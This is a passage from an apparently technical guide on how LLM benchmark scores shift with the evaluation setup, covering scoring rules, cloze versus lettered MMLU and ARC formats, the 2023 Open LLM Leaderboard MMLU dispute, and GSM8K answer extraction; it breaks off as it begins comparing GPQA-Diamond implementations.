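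A mistake of this kind affected the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. In the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one of them traced the gap to how the leaderboard's version of the harness encoded the prompt and answer. A later version raised the scores of LLaMA models by about five points on average, and LLaMA-65B reached 63.7, matching Meta's figure. The users did not establish exactly which tokens were wrong, though a stray token before each answer would be enough to distort the scores.

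The error seemed to affect only LLaMA models. Falcon-40B ranked above them on MMLU until Hugging Face corrected the table, and at least one user concluded that the bug explained its lead. Every model had answered the same questions in the same version of the harness. A reader who credited Falcon's lead to its training data would have been misled by an error in the handling of LLaMA's tokens.

### Answers the model would not have written

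The harness picks one of the offered answers even if the model would have written something else, as with the "Zygote" question. In the example about water in the air, the three answers have probabilities of about 1.8%, 0.25% and 0.07%, and nearly 98% of the probability is on other text.

The harness also has a stricter metric, exact_match_mc, which counts a question as correct only if the model would have written the right answer by taking the most probable token at each step. When a task has just one text to score, such as the missing last word in LAMBADA, acc has this stricter meaning too, so two columns called acc can measure quite different things.

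Accuracy can also miss gradual progress in training, since a question scores 0 until the model ranks the right answer above the others. Qian and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer was a better measure for small models early in training, but that accuracy became increasingly competitive with larger models.

A model may put some of its probability on correct answers that are worded differently from the listed one. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and offers "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", an unlisted correct answer. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get the highest score even though the model would hardly ever generate it. An answer with many common synonyms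 is at a disadvantage against one with few.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting for this with mutual information, which measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. "Whirlpool bath" does well by this measure because it is rare in general but far more probable after the question. They estimated an answer's probability without the question by giving the model only a short phrase from the end of the prompt, such as "because", since estimates with no context at all varied wildly. Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, scoring by mutual information was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the test sets.

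"Surface Form Competition" also tested whether competition between wordings caused the low raw scores. One question in COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, asks why a bar closed and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed version used each reason as the prompt and took the harness-style score of "the bar closed". Since the scored text was always the same, different wordings could not compete. In this example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer about 55 times less probable in the original version but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

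The overall results are less convincing. If competition had been holding raw scores down, reversing the questions should have raised them. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, with an average gain of less than one point. For most models, mutual information on the original questions was more accurate than raw scoring on the reversed ones, so it probably corrects for something besides competing wordings. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the more natural phrasing of the original questions.

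*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition between different wordings of the same answer cannot change the choice if the probability left for all other texts is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other texts. Even if every one of them were another way of saying "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

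They then tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Listing the options in the prompt moved most of the probability onto them. On MMLU, their combined share rose from almost zero to an average of 67%, even without the question. Adding the question raised that share by only about 3 points, but accuracy by about 12. When the prompt also included two solved examples with their options listed, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers.

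However, removing the competition did not reliably improve accuracy. Two of the base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 called curie, did best when the prompt contained only the question, even though the offered answers had the least probability then. The largest GPT-3 base model's accuracy hardly changed. Two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, did much better when the prompt listed the options, but their tuning had probably adapted them to such prompts, so this is weak evidence that competition was the problem.

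Mutual information always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models when the prompt included them. It is also biased against answers that are correct for many questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend it for base models with the options left out, and raw scores for instruction-tuned models with lettered options. All six of their models date from 2022 or earlier, so the advice for base models may not hold for stronger ones.

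Neither correction helps with an answer like "all of the above". When the prompt omits the options, the harness scores this phrase even though the model never receives the answers the phrase refers to.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

The same sum of logarithms can score a whole document, with no question or answer. The harness puts a special start token before the document so that the first real token has something to follow, and then adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens. Let L be the total for a collection of documents, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes. The two usual measures are:

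```
perplexity    = exp( -L / N )
bits per byte = -L / ( B × ln 2 )
```

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a compression program using the model's predictions would need to store each byte of the text. Lower values are better for both measures.

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because N, the number of tokens, does. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-byte text a log-likelihood of −500. The first splits the text into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of exp(2), or 7.4. The second splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of exp(2.5), or 12.2. The second looks much worse, although both models assign the text the same probability. Its perplexity is higher because its tokens cover more text on average and are harder to predict. Both models have 0.72 bits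 per byte, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The harness also reports perplexity per byte, which contains the same information as bits per byte, and perplexity per word. The per-word figure is less dependable because, by default, the harness splits text into words at spaces and line breaks, which does not work for languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words.

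Bits per byte makes the comparison independent of the tokenizer but not of the training data. A model trained on a lot of Wikipedia will usually predict Wikipedia articles better than one trained mostly on program code, but this is only weak evidence that it would answer questions better. Scores are also comparable only on the same text. A Russian letter takes two bytes and an English one takes one, so a model with the same loss per letter in both languages gets half as many bits per byte in Russian.

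### Documents longer than the context window

A model with a 2,048-token context window cannot take in a 4,500-token document at once, so the harness splits it into windows that score 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens, and adds up the results. The model has to predict token 2,049, the first token scored in the second window, from only one earlier token. Predictions with so little context are much harder, an effect that Ofir Press and colleagues studied in 2020 and called the "early token curse".

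A model with an 8,192-token window processes the whole document at once, so it predicts tokens with little context only at the beginning. It will usually get a lower perplexity and fewer bits per byte than a model with a shorter window, even if it predicts no better when both have the same amount of context.

The fix is to let the windows overlap and score only the new tokens in each. If a 2,048-token window moves forward 512 tokens at a time, every token after the first window has at least about 1,500 tokens of context, but scoring can take four times as much computation. The harness avoids most of that extra computation by overlapping only the last window. In the example, it fills that window with earlier tokens and scores only the final 404.

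The advantage shrinks as windows get longer, because fewer tokens fall near the start of a window. It is also a real advantage for someone who wants a model to read long reports. But a researcher comparing two training datasets should give both models the same window length, or the scores will partly measure how much text each model could take in.

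## Cloze and lettered questions: one benchmark, several scores

Before applying any of these scoring rules to a multiple-choice question, a tester must decide whether to list the options in the prompt and which strings to score. Three combinations are common, and they can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

### The three formats

In the cloze format, the model sees only the question. Here is a made-up example:

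```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Answer:
```

The letter and hybrid formats share a longer prompt, which lists the options:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A. iron
B. mercury
C. copper
D. tin
Answer:
```

| Format | Options in the prompt | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | No | "iron", "mercury", "copper", "tin" |
| Letter | Yes | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
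| Hybrid | Yes | "iron", "mercury", "copper", "tin" |

The cloze format is closest to pretraining, because the model just continues a text. But the prompt doesn't list the options, so the model can't compare them, and a question such as "Which of these animals is the heaviest?" makes little sense without the list. The score also depends on how long and how common each answer is.

With letters, all the scored strings have the same length and the model can compare the options. But it must also match "mercury" to its label in the list, B, and give B a high probability. A model may have learned that mercury is liquid and still fail at this.

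Spaces can cause trouble here too, because the B at the start of a line in the list and the B after "Answer:" may be different tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, avoids this by putting a space before each letter in the list.

In the hybrid format, the model doesn't need to use labels because it can repeat the answer text from the list, but the problems of answer length and common words come back.

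### The MMLU dispute of 2023

Meta's LLaMA models scored poorly on the Open LLM Leaderboard partly because of faulty tokenization and partly because the leaderboard's harness used a different MMLU format from Meta's.

This came out in a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One of the first people to reply pointed out that MMLU is very sensitive to the prompt and that Meta had not published its prompts. Other users had come close to Meta's scores with HELM, an evaluation program from Stanford University. Then the person who had run MMLU for the LLaMA paper posted the prompt, which consisted of the question, four lettered options and "Answer:". In the example, the right answer was option B, "4". Meta's code treated "B" as the answer, while the harness used "4".

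Hugging Face then tested eight models with three programs, all using five solved examples:

- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM had the model write its answer and gave a point only if it wrote the correct letter.
- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent.

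| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code but 3.9 points lower with the harness. Falcon-7B rose from last place to fifth, just ahead of LLaMA-7B. The harness scores covered a range of 19 points, compared with 38 for the original code, because strong models scored lower and the weakest ones scored higher.

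Accounts differ on what the old harness scored. Hugging Face says it scored the letter followed by the answer text. Biderman and colleagues say it scored the text alone, which is the hybrid format. Their account, which matches the explanation in the forum thread, is probably correct.

The prompts also differed. The harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", and both HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question. These details had some effect, since HELM gave five of the eight models higher scores than the original code did, by up to 2.4 points. That could not happen with identical prompts and questions, because a correct letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters. But the scores from HELM and the original code, which both used letters, were still much closer to each other than to the harness's scores,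 so which strings were scored probably mattered much more than the wording. For the LLaMA models, some of the gap may also have come from the tokenization error.

People in the thread disagreed about whether this mattered. One user argued that the absolute scores didn't matter because every model got the same prompt, so their relative quality would still show. A reply from the harness side agreed that the format shouldn't matter, and added that if it did, this would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". Hugging Face's results show that the format did matter, because it changed the order of the models.

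Hugging Face also describes a hypothetical developer who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B. The harness would score the copy at 48.8%, about 15 points below the published score, and the developer would conclude that the training had gone badly wrong.

A user called olmer wrote a change that made the harness follow the original code. With this change, LLaMA-13B matched Meta's published 46.9%, and LLaMA-7B scored 32.2% against Meta's 35.1%. Hugging Face then began rerunning all the leaderboard's models. Biderman and colleagues associate the old method with harness versions before 0.4.0, so an MMLU score from one of those versions may not be comparable with a score from a newer version.

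### Five models in different formats

Biderman and colleagues later measured the effect of format directly. They used harness version 0.4.2 to test five base models with no solved examples, and ranked the answers by raw log-likelihood.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letter | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
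| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 3 points on ARC-Challenge and below 1 point on MMLU. Llama-2-7B therefore did about equally well in both ARC formats, while the other models' scores changed by much more than chance would explain.

Mistral-7B beats Falcon-7B by 10 points in the cloze format and by 46 points in the letter format. Like GPT-NeoX-20B, Falcon-7B scores near chance in the letter format, although its cloze score shows that it has learned some science.

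The two MMLU columns are a cleaner test of how well a model uses labels, because they use the same prompt and differ only in the scored strings. Mistral-7B gains 10 points when the harness scores letters, and Falcon-7B loses almost 4.

These differences make published tables hard to use. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from several sources. For Llama-3-8B, the Open LLM Leaderboard listed 60.2% and Meta's model page listed 78.6%, both under the name "25-shot ARC-Challenge". The leaderboard used the cloze format, while Meta used letters. Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B were less than 1 point apart on the leaderboard but 11 points apart in Meta's figures.

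Readers often can't tell which format a developer used. Only the letter format gave numbers similar to the ARC scores that the Mistral and Llama teams published, so Biderman and colleagues believe both teams used it without documenting it. Gu and colleagues, however, list the scores in the Llama 2 paper as cloze and the format in the Mistral 7B paper as undocumented or mixed.

### Answer order and labels

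If the letter format measured only knowledge, scores would not depend on which letter the right answer had. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a version of the harness and eleven models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and phi families. In one experiment, the researchers moved the right answer to every MMLU question to the same position and gave the models no solved examples.

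| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 53.1 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 71.8 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

Llama-2-7B favours A so strongly that it moves from last of the eleven models to first when every right answer is A. No real benchmark has such an answer key. When the right answers are spread over the four letters, a preference for one letter mostly lowers the score, because it can make the model choose that letter on questions it would otherwise get right.

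The labels also matter. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with $, &, # and @, all eleven models scored lower, by 2 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, 17 for Mistral-7B and 23 for phi-2. The questions and answers were the same, so the models' original scores depended partly on their familiarity with lettered lists.

A more realistic test is to shuffle the options. Alzahrani and colleagues did this for three MMLU subjects, after rewriting answers such as "both A and B" that refer to other options. Yi-6B fell from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Llama-2-13B-chat rose from 31.7% to 37.6%. The three subjects together have only about 300 questions, so chance may account for part of these changes. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) also studies this problem.

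Small changes to the wording affected scores much less. Removing the subject name from the instructions changed no zero-shot score by more than 0.6 points, and ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" changed none by more than 1.4. Models can still be sensitive to particular words. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) describes a search for small edits to MMLU questions that change one model's answers but not other models' answers. Finding such edits shows that they exist, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

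Alzahrani and colleagues also compared the three formats and divided the log-likelihood of each answer text by its length. These are zero-shot scores for four of the models.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: cloze | Hybrid | Letter | MMLU: cloze | Hybrid | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 74.8 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 59.6 |
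| Yi-6B | 50.5 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 61.1 |
| Yi-34B | 61.5 | 83.0 | 90.7 | 49.3 | 59.5 | 73.4 |

They recommend the hybrid format as a compromise because it still shows the model all the options but reduces the preference for particular positions. Their figures give this some support. Shuffling the options in the three subjects reversed the order of 12 of the 55 pairs of models in the letter format and 6 in the hybrid format.

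But Mistral-7B scored 22 points lower on ARC-Challenge in the hybrid format than in the letter format, with the same prompt. It could evidently pick the right option by letter, but the probabilities it gave the answer texts often didn't reflect this. The likely reason is that a lettered list makes a letter the most probable continuation, so every answer text gets a low probability and the differences between them mean less. Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid scoring does not make rankings fully stable.

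### When models learn to answer lettered questions

Models learn to use the letter format partway through training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU in both formats throughout its pretraining. Early on, the cloze score was above chance but the letter score was not. The letter score began to rise at around 400 billion training tokens and ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. A developer who used only the letter format would have seen no progress on MMLU during the first part of the run.

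Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, at 105 points in its training on 230 individual facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play. They asked about each fact in six ways, with ten wordings for each. The multiple-choice options had numbers instead of letters, and the right answer took each of the four positions in turn.

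Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as known in a format if the model gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for guessing. They counted a format as learned once the model knew a quarter of the facts in that format. By this measure, the model learned to complete plain sentences by step 70,000, to answer open questions by step 85,000 and to answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. It took until step 868,000 to learn to pick the option that is *not* correct. The tested versions were about 14,000 steps apart, so the exact timing is uncertain.

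Elhelo and colleagues found that when the model already knew a fact in one format and could generally handle a second, it did not yet know the fact in the second format in 48% of cases. For a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50%. When the models could complete a fact in a sentence, they usually knew it in other formats too, but this was often not true of facts they first got right in multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

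The letter format is harder than the cloze format in that a model must be able to use labels, but easier in that a model that can use them needs less knowledge of the fact. For example, it can answer correctly by ruling out the wrong options.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched four finished chat models for the components that each fact depends on. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off a small set of components cut accuracy on a country's official language by 29% to 89% in one format, but by no more than 8% in other formats. If facts are partly tied to formats, a model may have no single amount of knowledge that a perfect format would reveal. The experiments covered simple, well-known facts, so the results may not apply to questions that need reasoning.

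### OLMES

Gu and colleagues designed OLMES as a single standard for weak and strong base models. It tests each model in both the cloze and the letter format and keeps the higher score. It fixes almost everything else in advance, including the prompt wording and five hand-picked examples for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The correct answers in these examples are balanced across the letters to avoid biasing the model towards one.

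OLMES also fixes the scoring rule for cloze answers. It uses mutual information for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides the score by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU and two other benchmarks. The remaining two use raw scores. Gu and colleagues chose these rules partly by testing 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On every benchmark, scores under the chosen rule were on average within about 1 point of those under the best rule for each model.

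On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were close to guessing in the letter format but clearly above it in the cloze format. For the strongest, Llama-3-70B, the letter format gave 93.7% and the cloze format 69.0%. Its error rate was therefore about five times as high in the cloze format. Some of the resulting OLMES scores are:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | Format kept | MMLU | Format kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
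| OLMo-7B | 46.4 | Cloze | 40.5 | Cloze |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | Cloze | 42.1 | Cloze |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.2 | Cloze | 46.2 | Letter |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | Letter | 54.4 | Letter |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3 | Letter | 55.8 | Letter |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | Letter | 64.0 | Letter |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.7 | Letter | 79.8 | Letter |

Answer order can still affect the letter scores. Gu and colleagues considered testing every question with its options rotated through all positions, but decided that the small gain in reliability did not justify the extra computing time. They argue that a model strongly biased toward one letter usually does better in the cloze format, in which case OLMES uses the cloze score.

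### One format for all, or each model's best

Biderman and colleagues recommend testing all models with the same prompts unless there is a good reason not to, and advise against choosing prompts that suit a particular model. A fixed format makes it clear what a difference in scores means, and it gives developers less room to try several set-ups and publish the one that scores best.

But using the same format for every model does not make the test equally suitable for all of them. Falcon-7B's score in the letter format barely reflects what it knows. The cloze format, in contrast, can hide large differences between strong models. The eleven models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested on MMLU scored within 9 points of each other in the cloze format, but their scores spanned 32 points in the letter format.

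OLMES applies the same rule to every model, so it does not allow the selective reporting that Biderman and colleagues warn about. It does not adapt to every peculiarity, so a model that can only handle options numbered 1 to 4 gets no special treatment. Taking the higher of two scores slightly favours lucky results, but the effect is usually less than 1 point on a benchmark with 1,000 questions.

A bigger problem arises when OLMES compares two models using scores from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-13B beats Llama-2-7B by 13 points, but the larger model was scored with lettered questions and the smaller one with cloze. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used cloze for both, the gap was 6 points. The leaderboard also used more examples and a different scoring rule, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the change of format could explain much of the difference. The 20-point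 gain from OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424 may likewise reflect both better knowledge of science and the newer model's ability to use letters, which can come from training on exam-style questions.

The cloze format is usually better for comparing training datasets using small base models, because their letter scores may all be close to chance. The lettered format separates strong models better. When a comparison includes both kinds of model, publishing both scores for every model is most informative. Adding letter scores to a cloze test takes little extra compute, because it requires only one more run per question.

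## How generated answers are scored

A tester can also let the model write its answer, and GSM8K requires this because the answer could be any number. The tester then has to decide when the model should stop writing and how a program will find the answer in the text, instead of choosing which strings to score.

### From text to score

A generation request contains a prompt, one or more stop strings and a length limit. The model writes one token at a time until it produces a stop string, reaches the limit or outputs the special token that ends a text. A filter then looks for the answer, usually with a regular expression, which is a search pattern such as "The answer is" followed by a number. The harness compares the extracted string with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

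LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* explains that a task can apply several filters to the same output, each with its own row in the results table. In its example, the model writes 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. One filter keeps only the first solution, another takes the most common answer among the first 8, and a third takes the most common among all 64. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and its wrong answers vary, the first solution is right 60% of the time, but the most common of 64 answers is almost always right. A score labeled only "GSM8K" could come from any of these filters.

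### Two ways to read a GSM8K answer

One GSM8K problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The reference solution has the steps 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, and ends with "#### 72". The dataset uses four hash signs to mark the final answer.

The harness reports two GSM8K scores. The strict-match rule accepts only a number that follows the hash signs, while flexible-extract takes the last number in the response. Here is how they treat four made-up responses:

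| End of the response | strict-match | flexible-extract |
|---|---|---|
| "48 + 24 = 72. #### 72" | 72, right | 72, right |
| "Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips." | No answer found, wrong | 72, right |
| "She sold 72 clips over the 2 months." | No answer found, wrong | 2, wrong |
| "The total is 96, not 72." | No answer found, wrong | 72, right |

The second response is correct, but the strict rule gives it no credit. The flexible rule accepts it, but still rejects the correct third response and accepts the incorrect fourth one.

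XTuner and Oumi, two programs for training models, use similar rules to reward correct GSM8K answers. According to a comment in Oumi's code, the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model". Such a reward trains a model to write the hash signs, which gives it an advantage under strict-match over an equally good model at arithmetic without this training.

Solved examples reduce this advantage because each one ends with the hash signs. In the thread *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a user ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples and got 76.7% under the strict rule and 77.8% under the flexible one, so the model evidently copied the layout almost every time. Both scores were about 7 to 8 points below the 84.5% that Meta reported, so the extraction rule could not explain most of the gap. Another user suggested applying the chat template and presenting the examples as separate conversation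 turns.

### Stop strings and length limits

When a prompt contains five solved problems, a base model often answers the sixth and then generates a seventh. Without a stop string, the flexible rule would take its number from the seventh problem.

A badly chosen stop string can also remove a correct answer. For GSM8K, an early version of the harness stopped at any colon as well as at "Question:". The thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gives an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which a model had to average three typing speeds. Its full response gave the correct answer, 52, after the hash signs. But the model wrote "divide by 3:" before its calculation, so the harness discarded everything after the colon and marked the response wrong. The flexible rule would also have failed, because the last remaining number was 3.

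This penalised models for how they punctuated their answers. Hugging Face replied that it had kept the harness's original GSM8K settings so that anyone could reproduce the leaderboard's results. EleutherAI had since changed the settings, but Hugging Face did not have enough computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models at once.

Other users found large gaps between the leaderboard's GSM8K scores and their own. In *GSM8K (5-shot) performance is quite different compared to running lm_eval locally*, mobicham got 76.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 68.7% on the leaderboard, while scores on the other benchmarks roughly matched. In *score gap between leaderboard and local running*, pearl7B scored 76.9% locally and 40.0% on the leaderboard. Hugging Face's staff suspected different harness versions in both cases. The colon rule may be the cause, but neither user tested it separately.

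Length limits matter most for reasoning models. A response that reaches the limit before the model states its answer normally scores 0, however good the reasoning. The research group Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions with four options each. A limit of a few hundred tokens, which is enough for many older chat models, would cut off most of its responses.

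### Temperature, system messages and reasoning traces

Temperature controls how randomly a program picks the next token. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 the program picks them at those rates, and at 0.5 the rates become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token.

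At temperatures above 0, two runs of the same test can give different scores, so testers often average several. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for GPQA-Diamond. Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but the software that runs the model can still affect the output. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) warns that vLLM, a program for running models quickly, occasionally produces different text from Hugging Face's library.

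A system message can specify how a chat model should format its answer, which makes the answer easier to extract. The harness can also begin the model's reply with fixed words, such as "The answer is: ", but then the model can't work through the problem before answering. For commercial chat models, EleutherAI recommends reading a few outputs first to check that the harness extracts the answers correctly.

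Reasoning models create another problem because their working may contain several possible answers. Suppose a filter takes the first number after "The answer is", ignoring capitalization, and the model writes "Perhaps the answer is 96. No, May was half of April" before concluding that the answer is 72. The filter would extract 96. In July 2025, EleutherAI added an option that removes the reasoning trace before scoring. The user specifies the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and the harness keeps only the text after it.

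### How often extraction fails

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) measured these failures on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 5,700 questions from a corrected subset of MMLU, at temperature 0 and with a limit of 512 tokens. The researchers extracted the answers with regular expressions and, separately, with xFinder, a language model trained to find the answer in a response. For comparison, they also scored the log-likelihoods of the four answer letters. The table shows averages over the eight models, in per cent.

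| Prompt | Accuracy, regular expressions | No answer found | Accuracy, xFinder | Accuracy, letter log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8 | 5.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 57.6 | 8.2 | 60.3 | Not applicable |
| Requires a fixed answer format | 57.7 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3 | 0.8 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning seems to be no better than answering in a fixed format when answers are extracted with regular expressions, but it is 2.3 points better when they are extracted with xFinder. The reasoning helped the models, but it also made their answers harder to find with regular expressions, and the two effects cancelled out.

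To check both methods, four people extracted the answers from 1,000 responses. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 100 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On step-by-step responses, the four people's agreement with one another was 97.0. Agreement with them was 90.3 for the better version of xFinder and 84.3 for regular expressions. Some responses had no clear answer, for example when the reasoning supported C but the last line gave A.

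### Why generation has gained ground

Commercial chat interfaces generally don't return the log probabilities that the first route needs, so anyone comparing a commercial model with an open one usually has to score written answers from both.

Reasoning models are another reason to score generated answers. A letter's log-likelihood straight after "Answer:" reflects how the model would answer without reasoning first, which can greatly underestimate a model that relies on long reasoning. Generated answers are also closer to how people use chat models, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

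Log-likelihood scoring suits base models better than scoring generated answers does, because these models often don't write their answers in a form that a filter can parse. Biderman and colleagues add that log-likelihoods can be used to rank small models that are too weak to write a usable answer.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of university-level mathematics questions, also argues for log-likelihoods, correctly noting that they need no extraction rule and involve no random sampling. Its further claim that log-likelihood scoring reduces the influence of option order is doubtful, because Alzahrani and colleagues found large effects of answer position when scoring with log-likelihoods.

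### The two routes on the same questions

In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) gave ten models the same multiple-choice questions and took each model's answer in three ways: from the probabilities of the letters, from the probabilities of the whole options, and from the text the model wrote. In the table, agreement is the percentage of MMLU questions on which a probability method chose the same option as the written answer.

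| Model | Agreement: letters | Agreement: whole options | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: letters | Accuracy: whole options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 23.9 | 37.1 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 59.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.3 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 76.4 | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
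| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |

Two random guesses among four options would agree 25% of the time, so LLaMA-1-7B's written answers were almost unrelated to its letter probabilities. For LLaMA-2-7B, scoring by letter probabilities and scoring by written answers gave nearly the same accuracy, even though the two methods produced different answers to 31% of the questions.

The choice of method also changed the ranking. Mistral-7B ranked third of the ten models by written answers and sixth by letter probabilities. Tuning usually increased agreement between the written answers and the letter probabilities. It did so for all three Llama 2 chat models, but for Mistral-7B, agreement fell from 43.5% in the base model to 39.2% in the instruction-tuned version.

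Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Lyu and colleagues scored the letters after "The correct answer is", where a colon or the word "option" may well be more likely to come next than a letter. Mistral-7B scored 38.5% this way, but 58.6% in Biderman and colleagues' zero-shot test, which scored the letters after "Answer:". Mistral-7B's low agreement is therefore weak evidence against letter scoring in general.

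The size of the disagreement also varied by benchmark. On Belebele, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, agreement between letters and written answers ranged from 56% to 93%. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-70B-chat scored 55.6% by written answers and 35.8% by letters.

For the newer models that Molfese and colleagues tested, agreement between the two scoring methods depended heavily on the prompt. Kappa between the letter probabilities and the answers human readers extracted was 74.7 when the prompt placed no limits on the answer and 94.1 when it required a fixed format. A model that must reply with a letter at once does nearly the same task under both methods, so the choice of method matters much less.

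Models in these tests could still see the options and rule out wrong ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removes the options and has a second language model check whether the written answer matches the correct one. This changed the ranking of models and revealed more room for improvement on benchmarks that had seemed almost solved. The method works only for questions specific enough to have a single correct answer without the options. It also brings back the Key Problem, since the tester must trust the matching model.

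### GPQA-Diamond in four libraries

Developers who all use generation can still run different tests. Epoch AI compared how four public evaluation libraries implement GPQA-Diamond:

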